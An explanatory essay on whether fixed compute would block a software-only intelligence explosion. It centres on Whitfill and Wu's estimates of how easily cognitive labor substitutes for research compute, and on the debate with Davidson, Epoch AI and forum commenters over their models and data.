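# Cheryl Wu on whether compute bottlenecks would block an intelligence explosion

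## What is the compute bottleneck objection, and who is Cheryl Wu?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster, so progress keeps accelerating. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the amount of computing hardware stays fixed and the AI systems improve only the algorithms, meaning the methods for training and running models. For example, if they find a way to run an automated researcher on half as many chips, the same data center can run twice as many automated researchers, which can then look for further savings. The software-only version could move very fast because a company can copy a better algorithm to all its machines almost at once, whereas chip factories take years to build.

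The compute bottleneck objection is that this loop would stall for lack of chips. ("Compute" means computing power.) AI research is largely trial and error. A researcher who suspects that a change in the training method will help has to train models with and without it and compare them. Those runs take up chips no matter how quickly the researcher came up with the idea. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no extra hardware, most of them might have to wait for machines.

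The dispute concerns two inputs to AI research, research compute and cognitive labor. Research compute is the computing power that companies spend on experiments, rather than on training the final model or serving users. Cognitive labor is the work of having ideas, designing experiments, writing code and reading the results, whether done by people or by AI systems that can replace them. If plenty of cognitive labor can make up for scarce experiments, fixed hardware is not a great obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first empirical estimate of how far cognitive labor can replace research compute. Parker Whitfill was then at MIT, and Cheryl Wu is a doctoral student in economics at Yale. They got opposite answers depending on whether the scarce input is raw compute or experiments near the size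 of the largest models.

AI companies have since moved some way toward the scenario. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. It also describes a possible future in which AI systems build their own successors and the pace of progress depends on the availability of compute, though it might instead depend on how fast those systems discover more efficient algorithms. The two sides disagree about whether the systems could keep discovering such algorithms without more compute.

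### How complements produce a ceiling

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If hiring vans becomes 1% more expensive relative to hiring cargo bicycles, and a delivery company raises its ratio of bicycles to vans by 2%, σ is 2. Inputs with σ above 1 are called substitutes. Inputs with σ below 1 are called complements, such as a bakery's ovens and bakers. More expensive ovens hardly change how many bakers the owner wants per oven, because even a hundred bakers with one oven can bake only what the oven holds.

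To get from this measure to a forecast, both sides of the AI dispute use the CES production function ("constant elasticity of substitution"), a formula that turns two inputs into output with the same σ at every scale. With K for research compute and L for cognitive labor, it reads:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight on compute, γ, is between 0 and 1. If we choose units so that today's compute and labor each equal 1, output is also 1, and any later value of F is a multiple of today's research effort.

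Now hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a larger L makes the labor term smaller, and in the limit that term vanishes. Only the compute term remains:

maximum output = γ^(σ/(σ−1))

With γ = 0.5 and σ = 0.7, the exponent is −7/3 and the maximum is 2^(7/3), or about 5. Most of the gain comes early. Ten times the labor multiplies output by 2.4, a hundred times by 3.7, and a million times by 5.0, which is close to the maximum. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas, and a millionfold increase in labor would multiply output by 1,000. At σ = 2, it would multiply output by about 250,000.

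The ceiling also depends on the weight on compute, γ, which most people in the debate have set at one half with little discussion. With σ still at 0.7, the ceiling rises to about 17 if γ is 0.3 and falls to 2.3 if γ is 0.7.

In this debate the output is the pace of software progress, so a ceiling of 5 means algorithms could improve at most five times as fast as today, however many automated researchers a company ran and however clever they were. The skeptic then argues that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each further improvement needs more experiments than the last. Once research is running at its maximum speed on fixed hardware, progress therefore slows.

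### The argument in spring 2025

In the spring of 2025, a value of σ for AI research was still missing. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, raised the problem in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a wider essay about the economics of automation. They reckoned that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input, but they doubted that it was. Among software fields, AI had seen both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three to four times a year, which suggested to them that experiments contributed a good deal to the progress. They granted that this pattern could not settle whether experiments and thinking are complements, and that they knew of no good estimate of σ.

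Epoch AI therefore borrowed an estimate from manufacturing. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) used data on individual plants to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labor in US manufacturing, and found that it had been stable at about 0.7 since 1970. Epoch AI concluded that if σ were similar in AI research, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

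Tom Davidson, who works at the research organization Forethought, had just co-published a report arguing that such an explosion might well happen. He called compute bottlenecks the best objection to this view and answered it at length on 4 April in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He could not tell where "less than an order of magnitude" came from, so he rebuilt the argument from the CES function and got a maximum speed of "6X". His calculation is the same as the one above, but it uses the related parameter ρ, which equals (σ−1)/σ. A σ of 0.7 gives a ρ of −0.43. Davidson rounded this to −0.4, which raised the ceiling from 5.0 to 5.7, and then rounded the ceiling up to 6.

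The rounding does little harm at that end of the scale, but the ceiling climbs steeply as σ approaches 1. These are the maximum speeds with equal weights on compute and labor, mostly from Forethought, with the corresponding σ:

| ρ | σ | Maximum pace of software progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
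| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies anything from a doubling of research speed to a hundredfold increase. An error of 0.1 or 0.2 in σ can therefore change the prediction from brisk research to something close to an explosion, so using an estimate from factories is risky even if they resemble AI companies.

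He gave seven reasons for expecting AI research to be more flexible than manufacturing, in roughly ascending order of importance. The last is that there are several ways to improve AI and only one has to work. Automated researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build better software around existing models, or have models generate useful training data. The CES function treats research as a single process limited by its scarcest input. If there are many possible processes, a compute bottleneck has to block all of them.

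Davidson's next reason is that the ceilings seem too low. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited expert labor could, for example, optimize every layer of the software, stop unpromising runs early, and think of better ideas to test. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements, and he concedes that a skeptic could accept a low maximum.

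Another claim is that compute is the wrong thing to count, because researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so the second input grows along with the first. The natural reply is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms do not give a company more of those, because the largest models keep growing. Davidson answered that smaller experiments may be enough. He also argued that over the previous decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This second answer is weaker because individual companies do the research,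 and a company that multiplies its spending can keep up its own supply of large experiments even while the world total falls. Whitfill and Wu later built a version of their model around this disagreement.

Davidson concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 (σ between 0.83 and 1), and argued that within this range compute would hardly limit progress in the early stages. This is about right for a hundredfold increase in labor, where the two ends of his range give speedups of 6 and 10, but at a thousandfold the speedups are already 10 and 32. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, he put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion at 10–40%. His definition is demanding, requiring effective training compute (actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Forethought labels the piece a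 rough research note, and Davidson was unsure whether he and Epoch disagreed about the bottom line.

### Why a factory figure is weak evidence

Neither side had data on AI research. The manufacturing estimate is serious work, but it varies even within manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2021), the published version of the study, gives a range of 0.5–0.7 with a slight decline since 1970, and the working paper reports substantially higher values in less-developed countries. In the ceiling formula with equal weights, values of 0.5–0.7 give a maximum speedup of between 2 and 5. Their aggregate figure also combines substitution inside each plant with the movement of production between plants that use more or less capital. That movement has no obvious counterpart within a single AI company deciding how to split its budget between salaries and chips.

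Applying the estimate to an intelligence explosion raises other problems. According to Forethought, economists often estimate such elasticities where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise cognitive labor by several orders of magnitude while compute stayed fixed. Nobody has tested the CES function over a range like that. The estimates also describe what happens when firms hire more workers, but the central feature of the scenario is workers who become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that a staff who were all as good as the company's best employee would make progress six times as fast as a staff of median employees. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but factory data cannot capture the effect they describe.

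Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson borrows an explanation from the economist Chad Jones, who argues that a firm with a sudden surplus of labor cannot use it well at first but eventually invents production methods that can. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks. All of these points make 0.7 a less reliable estimate for AI research, and most suggest that it is too low, but none provides a better number. Finding one required data on what AI companies pay for researchers and chips, and how much of each they use.

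### Wu and the 2025 study

Cheryl Wu studied mathematics and economics at the University of Chicago and started her PhD at Yale in 2023, with growth and trade as her fields. Much of her research is on how societies adopt new technology, including a project in progress on the adoption of Western learning in Japan during the Meiji Restoration. In 2026 she became a Winter Fellow at GovAI, a research organization that works on AI governance. Her staff page, GovAI's *Cheryl Wu*, now lists her as a Research Scholar working on the economics of AI and on US–China competition. She and Whitfill have also studied whether coding tests overstate what AI can do. They wrote METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) with Joel Becker and Nate Rush. In that study, maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written code that had passed an automated test and would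 have rejected roughly half of it.

The compute study began as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum around June 2025, and Whitfill and Wu thank the forum's commenters in the acknowledgments. They released it as a preprint in July and revised it in August. Wu (2026) lists it on her CV under research notes, separate from her working papers, which suggests that she and Whitfill give it less weight than a working paper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Wu and Whitfill co-wrote, calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and still lists experimental compute among the possible bottlenecks.

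## Under what conditions would fixed compute stop the explosion?

When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Whether that ceiling stops an intelligence explosion also depends on how quickly researchers run out of good ideas. Whitfill and Wu combine the two in one equation. They write A for algorithm quality, meaning how much useful AI work a given amount of compute yields, and assume that it improves at this rate:

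dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K_res, L)^λ

F is the CES function of research compute (K_res) and cognitive labor (L), and θ is a constant that sets overall research productivity.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, discounts research effort because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 52%. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. At φ = 1, a constant research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. Below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. Above 1, each gain makes the next one easier.

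Now suppose someone builds an AI system that can do everything a human AI researcher does. Running one copy costs c units of compute, and the company has K_inf units of inference compute, the computing power for running finished models. It can then run A·K_inf/c copies, so total labor becomes:

L = H + A·K_inf/c

where H is the human staff. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for 10,000 copies has 11,000 researchers in all. If they double A, the same chips run 20,000 copies and the total rises to 21,000, without a new chip or a new hire. As this loop repeats, the human staff soon hardly matters, and L grows in proportion to A. (The company need not devote all its inference compute to research. If it devotes a tenth, c is in effect ten times as high.)

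Whitfill and Wu hold everything except A fixed and define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in A. Under this definition, the number of AI researchers explodes. To conclude that the researchers also get smarter, Whitfill and Wu must assume that intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute grows.

### The three conditions

When L grows in proportion to A, the growth equation becomes, in the long run, dA/dt = constant × A^p, where p = φ + sλ and s is the percentage by which research effort F rises when labor rises by 1%. If p is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, and in the model A reaches infinity at a finite date. If p is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

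The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines what happens to s as labor becomes abundant. If σ is below 1, F approaches its ceiling, extra labor eventually adds nothing, and s falls to zero. An explosion then requires φ > 1. If σ equals 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), s stays at 1−γ and the condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1. Forethought assumed this case in its earlier report on the software-only explosion. If σ is above 1, labor can do nearly all the work of research, F eventually grows in proportion to L, and s rises to 1, so the condition is φ + λ > 1.

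The table works these out for φ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5:

| σ | Condition for an explosion | Value of p in the example | Each doubling of A takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 | 41% longer than the last |
| equal to 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.8 | 15% longer than the last |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1 | 7% less time than the last |

The same research field explodes only if labor and compute are substitutes. Even then, it may not explode quickly. Davidson requires a 100,000-fold improvement within a year, but if the first doubling took six months, that improvement would take about five years.

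Whitfill and Wu regard the condition for complements, φ > 1, as fairly implausible, though not impossible. If it held, a constant team of human researchers with a constant stock of chips could set off an explosion, because each discovery would make the next so much easier that progress would keep accelerating even without AI researchers. But existing estimates of the returns to research leave open whether φ + λ exceeds 1. They therefore treat σ as crucial, since a software-only explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1.

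These conditions describe the long run, but progress can accelerate before then. If AI systems do all the research in a field with φ = 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, p is 1.1 at first and progress accelerates. This happens even if labor and compute are complements, because extra labor is still useful. The acceleration ends once labor has grown about fivefold if σ is 0.7, or about a thousandfold if σ is 0.91. Neither case is strictly an explosion, but the second might be hard to tell from one while it lasted. Whitfill also granted in a forum discussion that σ might change over time. If it fell from above 1 to below 1, progress could take off and then fizzle out.

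### Counting experiments instead of chips

In the raw-compute version, the ratio of chips to researchers that a company needs does not depend on the size of its largest model. Whitfill and Wu saw a possible flaw here, since a company that trains larger models presumably has to run larger experiments too. In their frontier-experiments version, they replace research compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models:

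E = x · K_res / K_tra

K_tra is the compute the company uses to train its frontier models, so K_res/K_tra is the number of full-size training runs its research chips could do. The factor x, which is at least 1, accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000.

In the software-only scenario, K_res and K_tra are both fixed, so E is too. The same three conditions apply, except that σ now measures how easily labor replaces near-frontier experiments. A constant x doesn't change these conditions. But if automated researchers became better than people at extrapolating from small runs, x would rise and the company would get a larger number of useful experiments from the same chips.

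This way of counting had already come up in the comments on Forethought's post about compute bottlenecks. One commenter pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-millionfold in the 13 years since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, while the human labor devoted to frontier research had grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, labor should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should have been spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Under a CES function with σ at 0.7, a company that once split its research budget equally between chips and staff would now spend only about 1% of it on chips. But according to a news report that Whitfill cites, OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute in 2024 and $700 million on salaries. Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland (2025) make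 a similar argument about compute growth in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*.

Davidson found this argument persuasive against the simple model, and it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2 in that model. But he replied that the argument is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number he guessed had stayed level or fallen slightly. On this view, companies keep buying chips because they need far more of them to run the same number of relevant experiments, so high spending on compute is compatible with a σ well below 1.

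The need for experiments near the frontier probably differs from one kind of improvement to another, so a single x for all of them is a rough average. In the discussion under Greenblatt and Lifland's post, Davidson asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which were probably too weak to give any signal. Other commenters noted that many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. But some improvements have kept working through enormous increases in scale, including the transformer, the basic design of most language models.

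### What if better algorithms also make experiments cheaper?

Both versions of the model hold the supply of experiments fixed while labor multiplies. Davidson challenged this in the comments on Whitfill and Wu's original forum post, returning to the point from his own essay that more efficient software allows more experiments on the same chips. A should therefore multiply both inputs:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(A·K_res, A·K_inf/c)^λ

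This changes the result because the CES function has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. F now grows in proportion to A even if labor and compute are complements, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 in all three cases. The field in the table, with φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, would have an explosion whether σ was 0.7 or 2. Davidson left λ out of his equation, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so his condition was φ > 0.

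Another commenter doubted that the two kinds of efficiency would improve together. Most experiments involve training models, whereas automated researchers do their work by running finished ones. A method for compressing a finished model, for instance, makes researchers cheaper but does little for the cost of training. Davidson agreed that the two might improve at different rates and proposed one efficiency for experiments, A_exp, and another for cognitive labor, A_cog. With λ restored and constants left out, the equations are:

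dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp · F(A_exp·K_res, A_cog·K_inf)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog · F(A_exp·K_res, A_cog·K_inf)^λ

Whitfill worked out that when σ is below 1, research effort follows whichever input grows more slowly. If efficiency in labor grows more slowly, F grows in proportion to A_cog, and an explosion requires φ_cog + λ > 1. If efficiency in experiments grows more slowly, A_exp has to explode by itself, which requires φ_exp + λ > 1. If A_exp does not explode, A_cog can explode only if φ_cog is above 1, the unlikely case in which human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion. Davidson's simpler restatement is that, with complements, A_cog explodes if φ_cog + λ and φ_exp + λ are both above 1, or if φ_cog alone is above 1.

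Suppose again that λ is 0.6 and φ_cog is 0.5, so λ + φ_cog is 1.1. If φ_exp is 0.45, λ + φ_exp is 1.05, and growth explodes even though labor and experiments are complements. If φ_exp is 0.3, λ + φ_exp is 0.9, and the slow improvement in experiments prevents an explosion. If labor and experiments were substitutes, one sum above 1 would be enough for growth to explode. Whitfill concluded that the difference between complements and substitutes matters only when returns to research are high enough in one area but not in the other, and called this "an update for me".

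Davidson's objection succeeds against the raw-compute version, because better training algorithms would presumably let at least some experiments use less compute. Whitfill thought it reasonable to assume that the same algorithmic progress improves both inputs, though he said the assumption deserved discussion. He also pointed out that accepting it would change the raw-compute estimate of σ, since the cost of experiments would have fallen faster than chip prices suggest. But he and Wu kept the three original conditions when they revised the paper in August 2025, so its test for complements is stricter than the one he had derived in the comments.

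In the frontier-experiments version, the objection runs into a difficulty. Better algorithms increase the effective compute available for experiments, but they increase the effective size of the frontier training run by the same factor:

E = x · (A·K_res) / (A·K_tra) = x · K_res / K_tra

The two A's cancel, so a company whose research chips could run ten near-frontier experiments can still run only ten after doubling its efficiency. This is because its frontier model has also become more capable, and each relevant experiment has to match it.

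The company can avoid this by keeping its frontier model at the same capability. If it uses better algorithms to train equally capable models with less compute, it can run twenty experiments instead of ten, then forty. Whitfill raised this possibility tentatively, and Davidson agreed that a company could do it, at least for a while. At first, the explosion would only improve efficiency, giving the company more and more AI researchers of about the same ability. Davidson suggested that the company could later use this huge workforce to develop superintelligence, or train much larger models with the improved algorithms.

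A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post roughly estimates what a similar strategy would sacrifice. If automated researchers aimed at training runs of about 10^25 operations, they might give up a thousandfold in training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That loss is modest if research becomes ten times as fast. However, the discoveries might not carry over when the company returns to larger models. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms suited to GPT-2 may be bad for GPT-4, but they leave this loss of quality out of their equation.

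### Assumptions about AI labor

The model starts when AI can fully replace human researchers. Before then, any essential task that only people can do would limit progress, however many copies of the AI a company ran. Asked about this, Whitfill sketched an intermediate case in which human and AI labor combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. If AI does a share β of the research tasks, labor grows only as A^β, and the condition for σ above 1 becomes φ + βλ > 1. In the example from the table, AI would have to do more than 83% of the tasks. Whitfill offered the function as an illustration and said he did not have a good idea of its true form.

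The model also treats all labor as equal in speed and skill. A commenter objected that faster or more capable researchers might replace compute even if additional ordinary ones could not. Whitfill accepted that the model leaves this out.

Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate what such researchers would achieve by imagining three companies with the same total computing budget. A slow company has 800 middling researchers and one week. A normal company has 4,000 researchers and a year. An automated company has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the world's best hundred, and 50 years, to represent thinking 50 times as fast. They guess that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match the slow one. By analogy, they expect the automated company to progress at least 10 times as fast as the normal one, and their best guess is 20 times.

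That is well above the ceiling of about 5 that a σ of 0.7 implies, but the analogy works only if adding labor helps about as much as removing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that adding labor may help less. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its water would lose most of its harvest, for example, while a hundred times the water would add little. They doubt that AI research is like this, partly because it has already adapted to large changes in compute. The frontier-experiments version offers a different explanation for that evidence.

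## What did Whitfill and Wu measure, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. If a company chooses the cheapest combination of researchers and chips, its response to a change in prices shows how easily it can replace one with the other.

Write w for average pay, r for the price of a unit of compute and H for the number of staff. With a CES function, the cheapest combination satisfies:

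ln(K_res/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

So σ is the slope of a line, which Whitfill and Wu estimated by regression, a method for finding the line that best fits the data. Their main estimate for the raw-compute version is 2.58. At that slope, a tenfold rise in pay relative to the price of compute goes with about 380 times as much compute per employee (10^2.58). At the manufacturing figure of 0.7, it would go with five times as much.

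In the frontier-experiments version, a company buys experiments instead of raw compute, and each experiment costs more as its largest models grow. The equation gains a term for training compute:

ln(K_res/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln K_tra + constant

The constant now also absorbs x, the benefit of learning from smaller runs. In practice, the only difference between the two regressions is that the second controls for training compute. Both assume that AI systems did none of the research before 2025, so staff provided all the cognitive labor. Whitfill and Wu consider this assumption very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

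### The data

The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each observation is one company in one year. The regressions use 27 observations, although the stated coverage adds up to only 25.

| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (H) | PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
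| Pay (w) | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Salary is a constant 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute (r) | Epoch AI's data on rental prices for GPUs, the chips used for AI | Rental prices reflect the cost of chips that companies own |
| Training compute (K_tra) | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by year | A year without a major release has the same value as the year before |
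| Research compute (K_res) | One third of training compute | The ratio is the same for every company and year |

The company accounts are reliable but cover only 13 firm-years, so about half of the pay figures are estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used in a given year. They call research compute their coarsest variable. The one-third ratio comes from a single news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

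### Two opposite estimates

In the August 2025 revision, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 for raw compute, with a standard error of 0.34, and at −0.10 for frontier experiments, with a standard error of 0.18. A standard error measures statistical uncertainty, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. In both regressions, Whitfill and Wu give each company its own baseline, so permanent differences between companies do not affect the slope.

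These standard errors are probably too small, because the method behind them works best with many companies and the data cover only four. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the data, based on their own judgment of how unreliable each variable was. This raised the standard errors to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for frontier experiments. The plausible range for raw compute is then about 1.3 to 3.9. The range for frontier experiments extends to about 0.7, just high enough to include the manufacturing figure.

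A negative σ is impossible in the model because it would mean that companies use relatively more of an input when its relative price rises, which would not minimize their costs. Since −0.10 is well within the margin of error of zero, Whitfill and Wu treat it as zero, the value for perfect complements. In the ceiling formula, σ = 0 gives a maximum speed of 1, so even a million extra researchers would not speed up progress without more near-frontier experiments.

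The two versions give different results because they differ on what happened to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, yet companies in the data spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes.

However, near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper. By this measure, the growing share went to an input whose price was rising, which suggests that the two inputs are complements. A forum commenter explained the results this way, and Whitfill agreed. The commenter also noted that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018, and thought this made the case for complements weaker than expected.

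### Do the results hold up in other samples?

Whitfill and Wu repeated the regressions on parts of the data and with other measures of prices. These are the results, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Sample or method | Firm-years | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
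| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The DeepMind result is reassuring because DeepMind has the best pay data. The result for 2020 onwards is not reassuring, because an estimate of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67 is compatible with either substitutes or complements. The evidence for substitutes therefore comes largely from the years before 2020, when these companies were much smaller and worked on different problems. DeepMind, for instance, was then best known for systems that played games.

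With adjusted compute prices, the raw-compute estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the adjusted estimates "qualitatively similar", but this one has crossed 1, where the conditions for an explosion change. The new estimate is also only about one standard error below 1, so the data cannot distinguish it from the Cobb-Douglas case. Even if 0.89 were exactly right, the ceiling formula with equal weights on compute and labor would still allow research to speed up roughly 300 times, so compute would be a loose constraint.

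The paper does not explain the adjustment, but it is almost certainly the one Whitfill had worked out on the forum, where he reported the same estimate and standard error. He based it on Davidson's objection that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. Whitfill assumed that algorithm quality, A, doubles every eight months, and divided the price of compute by A.

His equation appears to leave something out, however. If better algorithms make each chip do more, then A belongs on both sides:

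ln(A · K_res/H) = σ · ln(w · A/r) + constant

The right side of Whitfill's regression includes the fall in the price of effective compute, but the left side omits the matching rise in the amount that companies had. This omission lowers the estimate of σ.

A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. If all the quantities follow steady trends, a fall in the estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89 implies that relative pay rose about 70% a year and compute per employee grew about fourfold a year. Algorithms that double in quality every eight months improve 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying both annual growth factors by 2.8 gives a σ of about 1.5, so the adjustment would weaken the evidence that compute and labor are substitutes but not reverse it.

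The eight-month figure is also uncertain. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) questioned the kind of estimate it comes from, because companies may decide how much compute to use partly based on algorithmic quality that outsiders cannot observe. But if trends are steady, σ in the full equation stays between 1 and 2.58 whatever the rate of algorithmic progress. The frontier-experiments estimate should not depend on A, which cancels out, and it hardly changes with the rate.

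### The missing data on experiments

The assumption that research compute is always one third of training compute weakens the frontier-experiments version most. The number of near-frontier experiments is x · K_res/K_tra, so it equals x/3 for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu point this out and warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

The regression models research compute per employee while controlling for training compute. But research compute is training compute divided by three, so the control accounts for it completely, and only the number of employees is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, a company facing a 10% higher ratio of pay to compute prices had about 1% more staff. It contains no information about how many experiments anyone ran. For the same reason, the regression's close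 fit (it explains 98% of the variation) is not evidence that the model is right.

The estimated level of research compute is also far too low. A forum commenter calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute across 2023 and 2024 at about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, worth around $30 million. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone.

Wu answered this on Twitter, and Whitfill wrote out her argument on the forum. Suppose true research compute is q times the figure they used. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by q shifts every point up by the same distance, which changes the height of the line but not its slope. Even a thirtyfold error therefore doesn't change the estimate of σ, as long as q does not vary with relative prices. If q rose over the decade as chips became cheaper, the raw-compute estimate is too low, and if q fell, it is too high. Whitfill added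 that the discrepancy should still make people less certain of the estimates, because it was unclear how companies measure research and training compute.

Better spending figures have since confirmed that the level is wrong. The one-third ratio compares $1 billion of research compute with $3 billion of training compute at OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two, and that the $1 billion is only the part of a larger expense assigned to that year. Epoch AI therefore combined them into about $5 billion of research and development compute.

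Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared such totals with the cost of the runs that produced released models, which are also the runs that the 2025 study counts as training compute. Those runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at another Chinese company, MiniMax. By this measure, everything other than final training runs costs between three and nine times as much as the runs themselves, rather than a third as much. (The ratio in actual computing operations is probably lower, because Denain and Wu expect experiments to use chips less efficiently.)

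The regressions give each company its own baseline, so differences between companies are not a problem in themselves. A change in the ratio within a company over time could be a problem, but data from a single period for each company cannot show whether this happened.

### Did companies face the prices in the data?

The method also assumes that companies could buy as much labor and compute as they liked at the listed prices. One commenter doubted this because of how Anthropic seemed to spend its money. He guessed that doubling its researchers would raise output by 50% and doubling its chips would raise it by 18%. If labor and compute combine as in the Cobb-Douglas case, a company that minimizes costs should then spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute. He estimated that Anthropic spent about a quarter as much on researchers as on research compute, a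 ninefold discrepancy. With OpenAI's reported spending, which Whitfill offered as better data, the discrepancy shrinks to a factor of about 3.6. The output figures are one person's guesses, but these comparisons suggest that something other than listed prices influences what companies buy.

The raw-compute estimate of σ may be too high because labor costs may have risen more, relative to compute costs, than the data show. A given increase in compute per employee would then imply a smaller σ. A company that is growing very fast has to train and manage its new staff, so an extra researcher costs more than their pay. Shares in these companies are also worth far more than they were in 2017, so assuming that salary is always 40% of total pay may understate what researchers have recently cost.

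The headcount data may cause an error in the opposite direction, because they include product and operations staff. Those groups probably grew faster than the research teams once companies had products to sell. If so, compute per researcher rose faster than compute per employee, and the raw-compute estimate is too low.

Anthropic got some of its chips through a partnership with Amazon, perhaps not at market prices. Companies may also have bought chips to earn revenue, or to have them ready for automated research. Whitfill accepted that hiring costs and bulk discounts could bias σ, particularly if they had changed over the decade. He suggested controlling for the previous year's staff as a partial remedy, but the published regressions do not include that control.

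Even with perfect price data, it would be hard to tell whether higher pay for researchers caused companies to buy more chips. If researchers learn to make better use of chips, companies may raise their pay and give them more compute. Pay and compute would then rise together even though the higher pay did not cause the chip purchases.

To guard against this, Whitfill and Wu used an instrument, a variable that affects compute per employee only through relative prices. They chose the general wage level for skilled workers where each company is based. The estimates hardly change, at 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for frontier experiments. But the instrument is only a borderline predictor of relative prices in the frontier-experiments version, with an F-statistic of 9.9 (economists usually want at least 10). An AI boom can also push up skilled wages in a city like San Francisco, and the instrument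 then has the same problem it was meant to solve.

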